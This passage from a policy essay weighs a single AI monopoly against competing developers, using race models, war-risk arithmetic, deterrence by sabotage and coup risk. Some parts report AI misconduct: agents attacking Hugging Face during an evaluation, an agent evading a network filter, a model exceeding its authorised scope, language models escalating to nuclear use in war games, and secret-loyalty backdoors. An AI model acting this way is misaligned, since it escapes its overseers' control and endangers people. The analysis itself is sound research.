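| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% | 70% | 40% |
| Their own capability | 50% | 33% | 75% | 58% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 30% | 75% | 54% |

In the model, less enmity between teams never makes the race more dangerous. The race is always at least as safe when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, as when teams know more. But making every team's capability public isn't always worse than each team knowing only its own, and at an enmity level of e = 0.5 it is slightly safer.

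More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The one exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, the chance of a disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

The model assumes that a team can choose total safety, so a team with no rivals would do that and run no risk. Real developers may not know how to make a powerful system safe, however long they wait. The model therefore supports the claim that rivalry adds danger, but it can't show that a monopoly would remove more danger than its own mistakes would add, because it leaves out those mistakes.

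### Races that luck can decide

The highest score always wins in that model, so a tiny advantage is worth a lot. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study two states and let luck play a part. If k is a state's capability minus its safety,

P(state 1 wins) = exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

They call m the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of the earlier model.

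More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly raises the chance of winning. The two models differ on information. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making capabilities public is riskier than keeping them private only if the race is highly decisive. In their main example, the switch comes at m = 6. States that can see each other's capabilities may relax if they find they are far apart, or start cutting corners if they find they are close. When luck matters more, cutting corners achieves less, and relaxing becomes the more important effect.

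This matters for the inspection schemes that some people prefer to a monopoly. If knowing each other's capabilities always made rivals more reckless, inspectors might do harm by publishing what they found. In the later model, publishing would do harm only if a slight lead nearly decided the race. Someone who expects the first project to automate AI research to win everything therefore has more reason to worry about this than someone who expects laboratories to keep overtaking each other.

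The states take fewer precautions if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, because each state's own precautions then protect it less and it depends partly on its rival's. Suppose neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 0.9 and the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's. Each state will then choose only 55% of the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered, as long as neither level reaches the maximum.

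The missile race shows how harmful private information can be. In the late 1950s, American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and they rushed to build their own. When they learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues match this and other episodes to their model's predictions, but they chose the cases as illustrations, so the matches don't test the model.

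A race can also be most dangerous when the rivals are moderately far apart. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can wait and learn before using a risky technology. In the model, a state that is hopelessly behind gives up. But if the rivals are bitter enemies and the weaker one is fairly capable, it will risk using an unsafe version, and the shared danger falls if it catches up. So merging Western laboratories to widen their lead over China could reduce the danger if China ended up too far behind to compete, but increase it if China were still close enough to take that risk.

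### How fast rivals would go

Some recent models drop the single choice of a safety level and ask how fast developers would go. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works out how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a laboratory will accept it. For N equal laboratories, the answer is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the market, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first part goes up with N because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The rest comes from the chance to take the prize from somebody else.

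Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 7.5% and π at one half. With these values, each of three laboratories would accept a month's delay only if it lowered the cumulative hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. If all three had to slow down together, none would lose its place, and a reduction of 0.25 points, about 1/33 as large, would be enough.

With these numbers, the three racing laboratories get from automated coding to AI that beats the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that fixed everyone's research share would lengthen this to 69 months and lower the chance to 6%. With two racing laboratories, the chance of catastrophe would be 53%.

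These percentages aren't evidence that AI is this dangerous, because Gan took the 75% starting risk from a published scenario and fitted κ so that the laboratories would race. If the starting risk is 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. The comparison between acting alone and acting together is more useful. When one laboratory slows to the coordinated pace by itself, the other two cut research only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the same rule would achieve if it bound all three.

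In the model, a complete merger would have the same effect as the common rule, if everyone keeps the rule, since the formula comes to r when N is 1. The model therefore gives a reason to prefer either one to voluntary restraint by a single company, but not to prefer a merger to the rule.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to supporting mergers. In its model, when the industry's fixed total resources are divided among more firms, the firms shift resources from safety to speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Consolidation can improve welfare in some of the environments the paper studies, but so can commitment devices and limits on resources.

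Rivals don't always race. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose their speed from moment to moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, which is a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no danger until the leading firm gets ahead of the safety knowledge. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Both firms do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing if the hazard from racing is above

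(1 − g)(α − β).

With g = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, this is 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster a year if a firm at top speed gains one unit of capability a year.

Two firms may race even if both would gain from pacing, because either could still profit by pulling ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, both patterns are stable, so the outcome can depend on what each firm expects the other to do. Holding back gets harder if firms can hide progress between developing a system and releasing it, because a firm that cheats then has longer to build a lead. On this view, a government might slow a race without merging projects by making laboratories reveal their internal systems.

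In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) add that firms may delay a release to learn from a rival's mistakes. They find that firms with more similar systems are more likely to release too early. This is another reason similar developers give less protection than their number suggests.

### Erosion that nobody chooses

In all these models, identifiable developers make choices. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how things could go wrong without anyone making an obviously bad choice. He imagines companies that hand more and more of their management to AI because those that do grow faster. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, too quickly for human directors or regulators to follow. Eventually they use up things people need to survive, such as drinking water and farmland, to make goods for other machines.

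No company or AI system in the story sets out to harm anybody. If one company keeps its human managers, it loses business to the others and the result is the same. Critch therefore thinks people should study the process as well as the individual systems. Making each company's AI obey that company wouldn't be enough, because an obedient AI would still help the company compete.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues made a broader version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Hobbes's sovereign had a reason to look after his subjects because he depended on them, and Kulveit and his co-authors think economies, governments and cultures serve people for much the same reason. If AI can do people's work more cheaply, institutions lose that reason, even if laws and voting rights stay the same. A government funded by taxes on AI companies may neglect its citizens as much as some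 governments funded by oil do.

These changes can reinforce each other. Companies that have grown rich through AI can lobby for weaker rules, and AI-made media can get people used to the results. By the time most people object, they may have little bargaining power left.

Shareholders and voters would have excellent AI advisers, so they would presumably notice the loss of their drinking water and want it back. But a shareholder gains almost nothing by holding back alone, and a country that restricts its companies may fall behind one that doesn't. People would need a government that could still act for them. The comparison with oil states gives some hope of this. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, so a government's dependence on its people's labour can't be the only thing that keeps it responsive.

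A merger of AI developers would do little about this. It would end competition to build the best AI, but companies would still compete to use it. If the merged project sold the same models to every company, Critch's companies could still automate their managers one after another. The project could refuse to sell for some purposes, but governments could impose the same restrictions on several developers without a merger. In either case, countries could still undercut each other, which is what Bostrom wanted a singleton to prevent.

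### Pledges and pauses in 2025 and 2026

There is evidence that competition has weakened safety commitments. In January 2025, President Trump cancelled his predecessor's basic safety reporting requirements for AI companies, and that summer the White House published "Winning the Race", a plan for removing barriers to innovation (Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026).

Some companies' safety rules allow competitors' behavior to affect their safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework warned that the company's adoption of the safeguards might depend on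 whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic had gone further than most by promising to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped this pledge from the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to the race models' prediction that the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead.

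But companies did pause some work later that year, after their systems had done alarming things. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then paused part of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside cyber evaluations and paused training in its riskier environments for several weeks.

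OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent got round a network filter during training. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Rivals kept announcing new models. Reuters published *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) on 22 September, and 9to5Google published *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026) on 30 September.

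A leading company can slow down while others keep going. OpenAI gave up a release though it knew its competitors had new models. Written pledges were also poor guides to behaviour. In February, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause, but by August it had paused some of its training anyway.

The cases are much weaker evidence of how competition affects safety overall. The companies stopped after embarrassing incidents, and a developer might get no such warning before a catastrophe. The companies also had commercial reasons to stop, since a model that ignores its instructions is a bad product and releasing it could bring lawsuits. A better test would be a company that gave up a profitable model because of a danger its customers neither noticed nor cared about. The pauses lasted weeks, while Gan's common rule delays the most powerful systems by more than four years, so companies could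 pause this briefly and still race quickly.

There is also no monopoly to compare these companies with. A company with no competitors might have begun a year-long pause in July, or it might have told nobody about the attack. The public record is skewed too, because companies announce their pauses but rarely the tests they skip.

### What a Western merger would change

In a note for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine the consequences of merging the Western AI projects. The clearest benefit is that Western companies would stop racing each other. Hadshar and Davidson expect this benefit to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the merged project might still compete and regulation could reduce racing without a merger. How much a merger would help therefore depends on how good regulation would be without one.

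Merging projects would also end some useful competition. Companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals. They also have a reason to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Hadshar and Davidson call these "races to the top". Nobody knows how large their effect is compared with that of races to the bottom, and they probably work better for visible faults than for rare, catastrophic ones.

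The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western computing power could make that race less intense by speeding up the West, because a larger lead gives the leader more time to slow down. Suppose the West would otherwise reach AGI in 24 months and China in 30, and pooling brings the Western date forward to 20 months. The lead grows from 6 months to 10. If China responds by merging its own projects and gets there in 25 months, the lead shrinks to 5 months. If bureaucracy also delays the Western project by two months, the lead shrinks to 3.

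Forethought also points out that a longer lead may go unused, because a government that created a project to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause, however far ahead it was. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, a merger could give China a reason to start.

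A merger might also make the remaining rivals more hostile. Companies competing for customers may not care much who builds AI first, but two national projects might care a great deal. The table uses the model from *Racing to the Precipice* to show how much this could matter. µ is still 1.5, and moderately hostile teams (e = 0.5) merge into two completely hostile blocs (e = 1).

| What teams know | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Three teams, e = 0.5 | Two blocs, e = 1 |
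|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 40% | 0% | 25% |
| Their own capability | 58% | 44% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 54% | 40% | 52% |

Merging five teams into two blocs lowers the risk in every row, though by only two percentage points when capabilities are public, but merging three teams into two raises it in every row. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a merger can make a race more dangerous.

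Merging projects should make AI models harder to steal, because one project has fewer security systems to defend than several do and would probably have better access to government protection. But Forethought expects a single project to attract more serious and earlier attacks, before its defences are ready. A very large project might even be easier to break into, since it would have more staff and buildings than the separate companies combined.

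If a rival steals the leading project's model, the project loses its lead. A merged project with a ten-month lead and a 50% chance of theft would keep a lead of five months on average, while separate companies with a six-month lead and a 10% chance of theft would keep 5.4 months. So merging could lengthen the initial lead and still leave less time for safety work.

Better security would help most against weaker thieves, such as criminal groups, who might fail to steal a well-defended project's models even if they badly wanted them. China has far more resources, and its motive to steal the models would grow along with the defences. Forethought therefore thinks a merger is more likely to stop dangerous AI from spreading widely than to stop China from getting it. The US government could also fund or require strong security at several companies. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle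 why that couldn't work, but they admit they aren't security experts.

They judge that the risk of concentrated power outweighs the benefits of a merger partly because they put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% would expect much more benefit from any reduction in racing. That person could agree with them about all of a merger's effects and still favor one, provided it slowed AI development and China didn't speed up in response.

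## Whether rival AI powers or a bid for monopoly is likelier to bring war

China might respond to a Western merger by attacking it instead of trying to keep up. Supporters of a monopoly usually think of the wars it would prevent once it existed, while opponents worry that somebody might start a war to prevent the monopoly itself. The *standing danger* of war between AI powers recurs every year while they remain rivals. The transition risk, which comes from one side's attempt to end the rivalry, lasts only as long as that attempt.

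AI could increase the standing danger of war in several ways. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that autonomous weapons could do great damage without clearly crossing the line into nuclear war, until an adversary uses force to stop them and the conflict escalates. AI might also find the submarines and missiles that now make a surprise nuclear attack futile. And if AI speeds up military decisions, leaders will have less time to call each other and calm a crisis.

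AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states might go to war, each expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already broken into its computers. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure protecting a nuclear arsenal. But a government that wrongly feared a first strike might still be quick to fire.

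### Why a state might attack before its rival gets stronger

Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) starts from the puzzle of why states go to war. War destroys things that both sides want, so there should nearly always be a division of the disputed goods that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1. Each would have a 0.5 chance of winning a war and would suffer losses worth 0.1 whatever the outcome. Each can therefore expect 0.4 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 0.4.

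States may fight anyway because each hides its true strength and has a motive to bluff. They may also fight because one of them can't commit to keeping a bargain once it becomes stronger. This *commitment problem* applies directly to AI.

Suppose one state's rival will soon have much better AI. After that, the state would win a war with probability only 0.3, at the same cost, so the rival would never need to offer it more than 0.2. Let the time before the change carry 10% of the weight in the state's calculations and the time after it 90%. Even if the rival hands over everything in dispute today, waiting is worth at most

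0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

Assuming a victory settles the matter for good, fighting now is worth 0.4 to the state, so it attacks. Yet both sides would have done better with a permanent split of 0.45 to 0.55. The rival would promise such a split, but nobody could make it keep the promise later.

In general, the state attacks if

p − c > w + (1 − w)L,

where p is its chance of winning now, c is the cost of war, w is the weight of the present and L is the largest share it can expect later. Changing any one of these enough would prevent the war in the example. The state would wait if it could count on a later share of more than a third, if its chance of winning now were below 38%, or if war cost it more than 0.22.

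The losses from a nuclear war would far exceed 0.22, which is why nuclear powers rarely consider fighting each other. A war over AI is therefore plausible mainly if a state thinks it can keep an attack limited, or if it fears that its rival's AI will soon make its own nuclear weapons useless.

The state must also believe that the AI will work. Suppose it gives the rival's breakthrough a probability of q and expects to keep half of what is in dispute if the breakthrough doesn't happen. Its expected later share is then 0.5 − 0.3q, and it attacks only if q is above about 56%. Governments that are sceptical about superintelligence are therefore less likely to attack, but they are also less careful about building it.

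### What each arrangement changes

A single national project could make several of these terms worse. If it extends the leader's lead, outsiders can expect less later. Gathering the work in one place could also make one strike more likely to stop it, as Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap*.

An international project would give its members more protection. In MacAskill's plan, votes and kill switches would protect their later share, so they would have little reason to attack. A country outside the project would face a stronger opponent and be less likely to win a war, but it might also expect even less from the future. The benefits MacAskill would offer outside countries help only if those countries believe the benefits will continue.

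Shared access aims to keep everyone's later share close to what it is now. But if recipients use the model through accounts the owner can close, they are still relying on a promise. The owner can't take back a copy of the model's weights, so giving out copies solves much of the commitment problem. However, every recipient can then misuse the model or lose control of it, and the recipients remain rivals.

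In the table, war costs the outsider 0.1 and the present carries 10% of the weight. The other inputs are only illustrative.

| What the outsider faces | Chance of winning now | Later share | Value of fighting | Most it can get by waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival pulling ahead | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.28 | Attack |
| A national project on one site | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.19 | Attack |
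| An international project it distrusts | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.19 | Attack |
| An international project it trusts | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.28 | Wait |
| Shared model weights | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.51 | Wait |

A coalition can't deter an attack by strength alone unless it is very strong. The outsider that distrusts it would attack even with a 35% chance of winning, because it expects so little from peace. It would wait only if that chance fell below 29%.

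### Why a race for monopoly may defeat itself

People who want America to race to build superintelligence usually assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, China has as much reason to stop an American project as America has to build one. They conclude that anyone who accepts these assumptions should expect a race to be extremely dangerous, but they don't claim that the assumptions are true.

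They see three ways in which the United States might race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but its power supply, data centres, supply chains and researchers would be very hard to conceal. Or China might think it could win the race itself, but that would require a close contest, which would leave none of the spare time for safety work that supporters of a monopoly hope to gain.

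If Chinese spies can copy the American models, the United States won't keep its lead. But if security is good enough to stop them, China may see force as its only option. The better security that people expect from a merged project could therefore make an attack more likely.

An attacker that didn't want all-out war might still hit data centres or chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, gambling that the United States wouldn't risk its cities by retaliating fully. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

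History gives some reason to doubt that nuclear powers would go this far. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The Soviet Union responded to the Manhattan Project by spying on it and building its own bomb, and the United States did not go to war to preserve its nuclear monopoly. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking the other over an activity that looks harmless, especially while officials regard superintelligence as science fiction.

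But they think this could change if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to avoid permanent domination. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already a possible cause of war.

A government might want a monopoly only to gain time for safety work, but its rivals would have trouble telling this from a bid for domination, since both require the same chips and the same lead. Someone who doubts that AI could give a decisive advantage has less reason to worry about an attack, but also less reason to fear losing the race and therefore less need for a national monopoly.

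### How much trust restraint requires

Katzke and Futerman think the AI race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each country wants to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Supporters of racing often describe the race instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does.

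Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability q. Holding back is then worth 10q, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is better if q is above 1/9, so the country needs to see only a little over an 11% chance that its rival will hold back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give less optimistic payoffs. Even after lowering the value of racing, they give a lone racer 3, the same as each country gets if both hold back. Both get 1 if both race, and a country that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, any doubt that the rival will hold back makes racing the better choice.

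Their case against racing therefore depends on other points that they make. Restraint by one country makes the other less likely to race, and cooperation brings additional benefits. If those benefits raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, a country would hold back once it was more than 50% sure of its rival. (They ask readers to take only the order of the payoffs seriously, but the tie between 3 and 3 is part of that order.)

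Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing looks rational. In it, the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10% chance of losing control, and that if it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. If American leaders think Chinese domination is as bad as extinction, they will build superintelligence. An agreement would change their minds only if it reduced the chance of China building it to below 10%. A smaller reduction would be enough for someone who thinks extinction is much worse.

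Inspections could provide that reassurance. Katzke and Futerman expect them to work better for superintelligence than for military AI in general, because the largest training projects need conspicuous data centres that are separate from most ordinary uses of AI. Inspectors could check these data centres without learning many military secrets. This advantage may not last, because better algorithms and chips could eventually let countries train dangerous systems at sites that are much harder to spot.

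### Whether a fast lead leaves time to attack

A supporter of racing can reply that an intelligence explosion would be over before anyone could attack. Katzke and Futerman partly agree. They think a decisive advantage would probably have to come suddenly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or intervene to stop it.

Suppose a rival needs three months to notice an intelligence explosion and prepare a strike. A leader that gains a decisive advantage within two months gets there before the strike. If it pauses for two months along the way to test its systems, the strike comes a month before it finishes. A very fast project may escape attack, but it gives up the time for safety work that was supposed to justify a monopoly. MacAskill's hope of pausing for a few months at a time depends on rivals not using the pause to attack.

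Rivals that expected the intelligence explosion to be too quick to interrupt would also have a reason to attack earlier, while the data centres were still under construction. A public programme like the one the US-China commission recommended would give them years of warning. But an early attack would risk nuclear war over a machine that may never work. The danger is probably greatest after governments come to believe in superintelligence but before anyone builds it.

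Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a faster explosion makes the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case no country would have the decisive advantage. They also doubt that a slight lead would be enough, since a state might need to be many steps ahead to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent.

The attempt could fail even if the leader got that far ahead. According to Rendall and colleagues, Aschenbrenner's plan relied on the United States being able to intimidate China into accepting its safety rules, or else to disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses. A worldwide monopoly needs some way to deal with countries that refuse to join, so part of the transition risk comes from the leader's own use of force.

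### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, suggested using the threat of attack to prevent a race. They called the idea *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. If any country tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project. The rivals would start with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks if necessary, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Expecting this, no country would make the attempt.

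MAIM would keep several AI powers in existence and stop each of them from seeking a monopoly. It would also give a country that was falling behind a cheaper option than war. In the earlier example, suppose an act of sabotage costs 0.02 and works with probability s. If it works, the state keeps half of what is in dispute, and if it fails, the state's later share is 0.2. If the state also holds half today, sabotage is worth

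0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.3s) − 0.02 = 0.21 + 0.27s.

This is better than a war worth 0.4 only if sabotage works at least 70% of the time. It would probably have to work repeatedly, because the other side could repair the damage and try again.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that sabotage will remain so reliable. A major AI project may use its own systems to find and fix security flaws, and even countries with strong cyber forces have carried out few very damaging cyberattacks during wars. If sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a government might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden system there.

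MAIM also requires every government to know which projects would provoke an attack. Such projects are harder to define for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI capabilities keep changing. Better algorithms could also let countries continue the race without large data centres that rivals could attack. And countries might train AI systems to spy on and overpower their rivals, which could make those systems more dangerous to everyone.

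Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are also doubtful, and titled their reply "Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more ambivalent. They think deterrence might buy valuable time if a catastrophe or a decisive advantage were close, but they can't say whether it would carry a greater risk of nuclear war than a race would.

Enforcing common limits on several developers may also require force. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated an international ban. A treaty would at least define a violation in advance and let inspectors check for one before anyone attacked. Katzke and Futerman hope that leaders who understood the danger of a race would rarely need to threaten force.

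### Language models in simulated crises

The standing danger also depends on how leaders use AI in a crisis. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But AI may still write the assessments and suggest the options that those humans see.

In an early test published in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries in war games. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and without a clear pattern. Arms races developed, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

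*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced their intentions and then secretly chose an action, anything from surrender to full nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

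At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full strategic nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through simulated accidents, which escalated a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing.

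Opponents backed down after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats or attacks. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

In every game about a rising and a declining power, Payne found models arguing that they should act before the balance shifted. This resembles the commitment problem, but it is weak evidence that the models worked out the logic themselves, since one of them cited a line in its instructions that the opportunity might not come again.

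In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a simpler test on a much larger scale. They asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and ran each prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 8% to 23% of responses, depending on the model. Recommendations to actually use nuclear weapons never exceeded 2%.

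These results differ greatly from Payne's, which is a reason not to treat either set of figures as a forecast. Payne's models played to win over many turns, whereas models in the benchmark made a single choice from a short list. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison. When they let models reject the listed options in some arms control scenarios, the models did so in 14 of 24 responses and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14.

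Their evidence about reliability is more useful. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so a leader who asked once could mistake a chance answer for a firm recommendation. The average rate of nuclear recommendations was 10% when the model was advising the United States and 31% when it was advising North Korea, though real differences in strategy may explain some of that gap.

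These experiments give governments good reason to test AI advisers repeatedly and under pressure. They don't show whether a world with fewer AI powers would be safer, because Payne always used two states and the benchmark tested one decision-maker at a time. A better test would run the same crises with two, three and five AI powers, and then let one try to gain a monopoly. A country with a monopoly would still need advice on how to treat other countries, and its adviser could be just as unreliable.

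### How long a monopoly must last to be worth the risk

The ongoing risk of war among rival powers depends on how many pairs of them might fight. If each pair has an independent 0.1% chance of war each year, the yearly chance of at least one war is 0.1% with two powers (one pair), about 1% with five (ten pairs) and 4.4% with ten (45 pairs).

In reality, some pairs are more dangerous than others. Britain and France both have nuclear weapons and are very unlikely to fight, and American AI companies don't go to war with each other. Merging Western AI developers would therefore greatly reduce their number without reducing the risk of war much.

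If rivalry between AI powers carries a 1% annual risk of war, the chance of at least one war in 50 years is about 39%. If a bid for worldwide monopoly had a 20% chance of starting a war but would end the standing danger if it succeeded, it would have to prevent about 22 years of rivalry to offset the risk of the attempt. If only one pair of powers was likely to fight, with a 0.1% annual risk, the bid would have to prevent more than 220 years of rivalry.

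A bid can also fail without causing a war. Suppose it has a 20% chance of starting one, a 40% chance of producing a monopoly peacefully and a 40% chance of leaving the rivalry as it was. The total risk of war over 50 years is then about 36%, only slightly below the 39% if no one makes a bid. The risk could exceed 39% if a failed bid made the rivals more hostile.

MacAskill's project would have to give way to a permanent treaty within five years of developing AGI. If the risk of war is 1% a year, five years of peace avoid only about a 5% risk. So a temporary monopoly would be worth a 20% risk of war only if it led to a settlement that lasted much longer, or if it prevented other dangers, such as a loss of control over AI.

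## How a single project can fail

If a bid for monopoly succeeded without a war, the project would have no equal, and most of the danger would come from inside it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The AI could do great harm even while behaving exactly as its operators intend.

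### Coups that need few people

In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Plotters have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the state running, and either group could refuse.

In a 2025 Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could do the work of these soldiers and officials, and would refuse to help with a coup only if somebody had trained it to. A head of state could replace human staff with AI systems that openly obey only that leader. An executive or engineer could train a *secret loyalty* into a model, which would serve its customers, including armies, normally until the person it secretly obeyed gave the order. A small group could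 also keep for itself AI systems that were far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

In a note for Forethought on merging the Western projects, Hadshar and Davidson explain why a merger would make such coups easier. A company with competitors has to sell its best models soon or lose customers, so the rest of the world gets capable AI too, whereas a monopoly can keep its best models to itself without losing business. Rival companies also employ people who could recognise a secret loyalty and would have a strong incentive to expose it. After a merger, most people with those skills would probably work for the organisation under suspicion.

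The project would also move closer to the government. The president has limited time, so a single project would get more of the White House's attention than each of ten companies could. It would gain access to state resources other than AI, and the project and the government would be less able to check each other.

Having several projects means having several groups of leaders who might attempt a coup. If each project's leaders have a 10% chance of attempting one, and a monopoly's leaders would succeed half the time, the monopoly carries a 5% risk. Five projects carry the same total risk if each attempt has about a 10% chance of success. To match the monopoly's risk, the other projects and everyone who uses their models would have to make each attempt about five times less likely to succeed. The mechanisms Hadshar and Davidson describe are reasons to think they might reduce the chance of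 success, but nobody knows by how much.

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively oppose a merger, mainly because of these mechanisms. They are more certain that nobody should be confident in its benefits. They also think that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than which one is chosen. A well-designed monopoly might be better than badly regulated competition, but a government able to design one could probably regulate several companies well too.

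A merger would add less danger if the industry was going to end up with one developer anyway. Rising training costs make that more likely, but Hadshar and Davidson doubt that they will leave only one. If industry revenue is $600 billion a year and each developer's costs are $200 billion, three equal competitors can break even. Competition law also discourages monopolies, and governments can work closely with several companies, as they do with defence contractors.

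### One flawed AI everywhere

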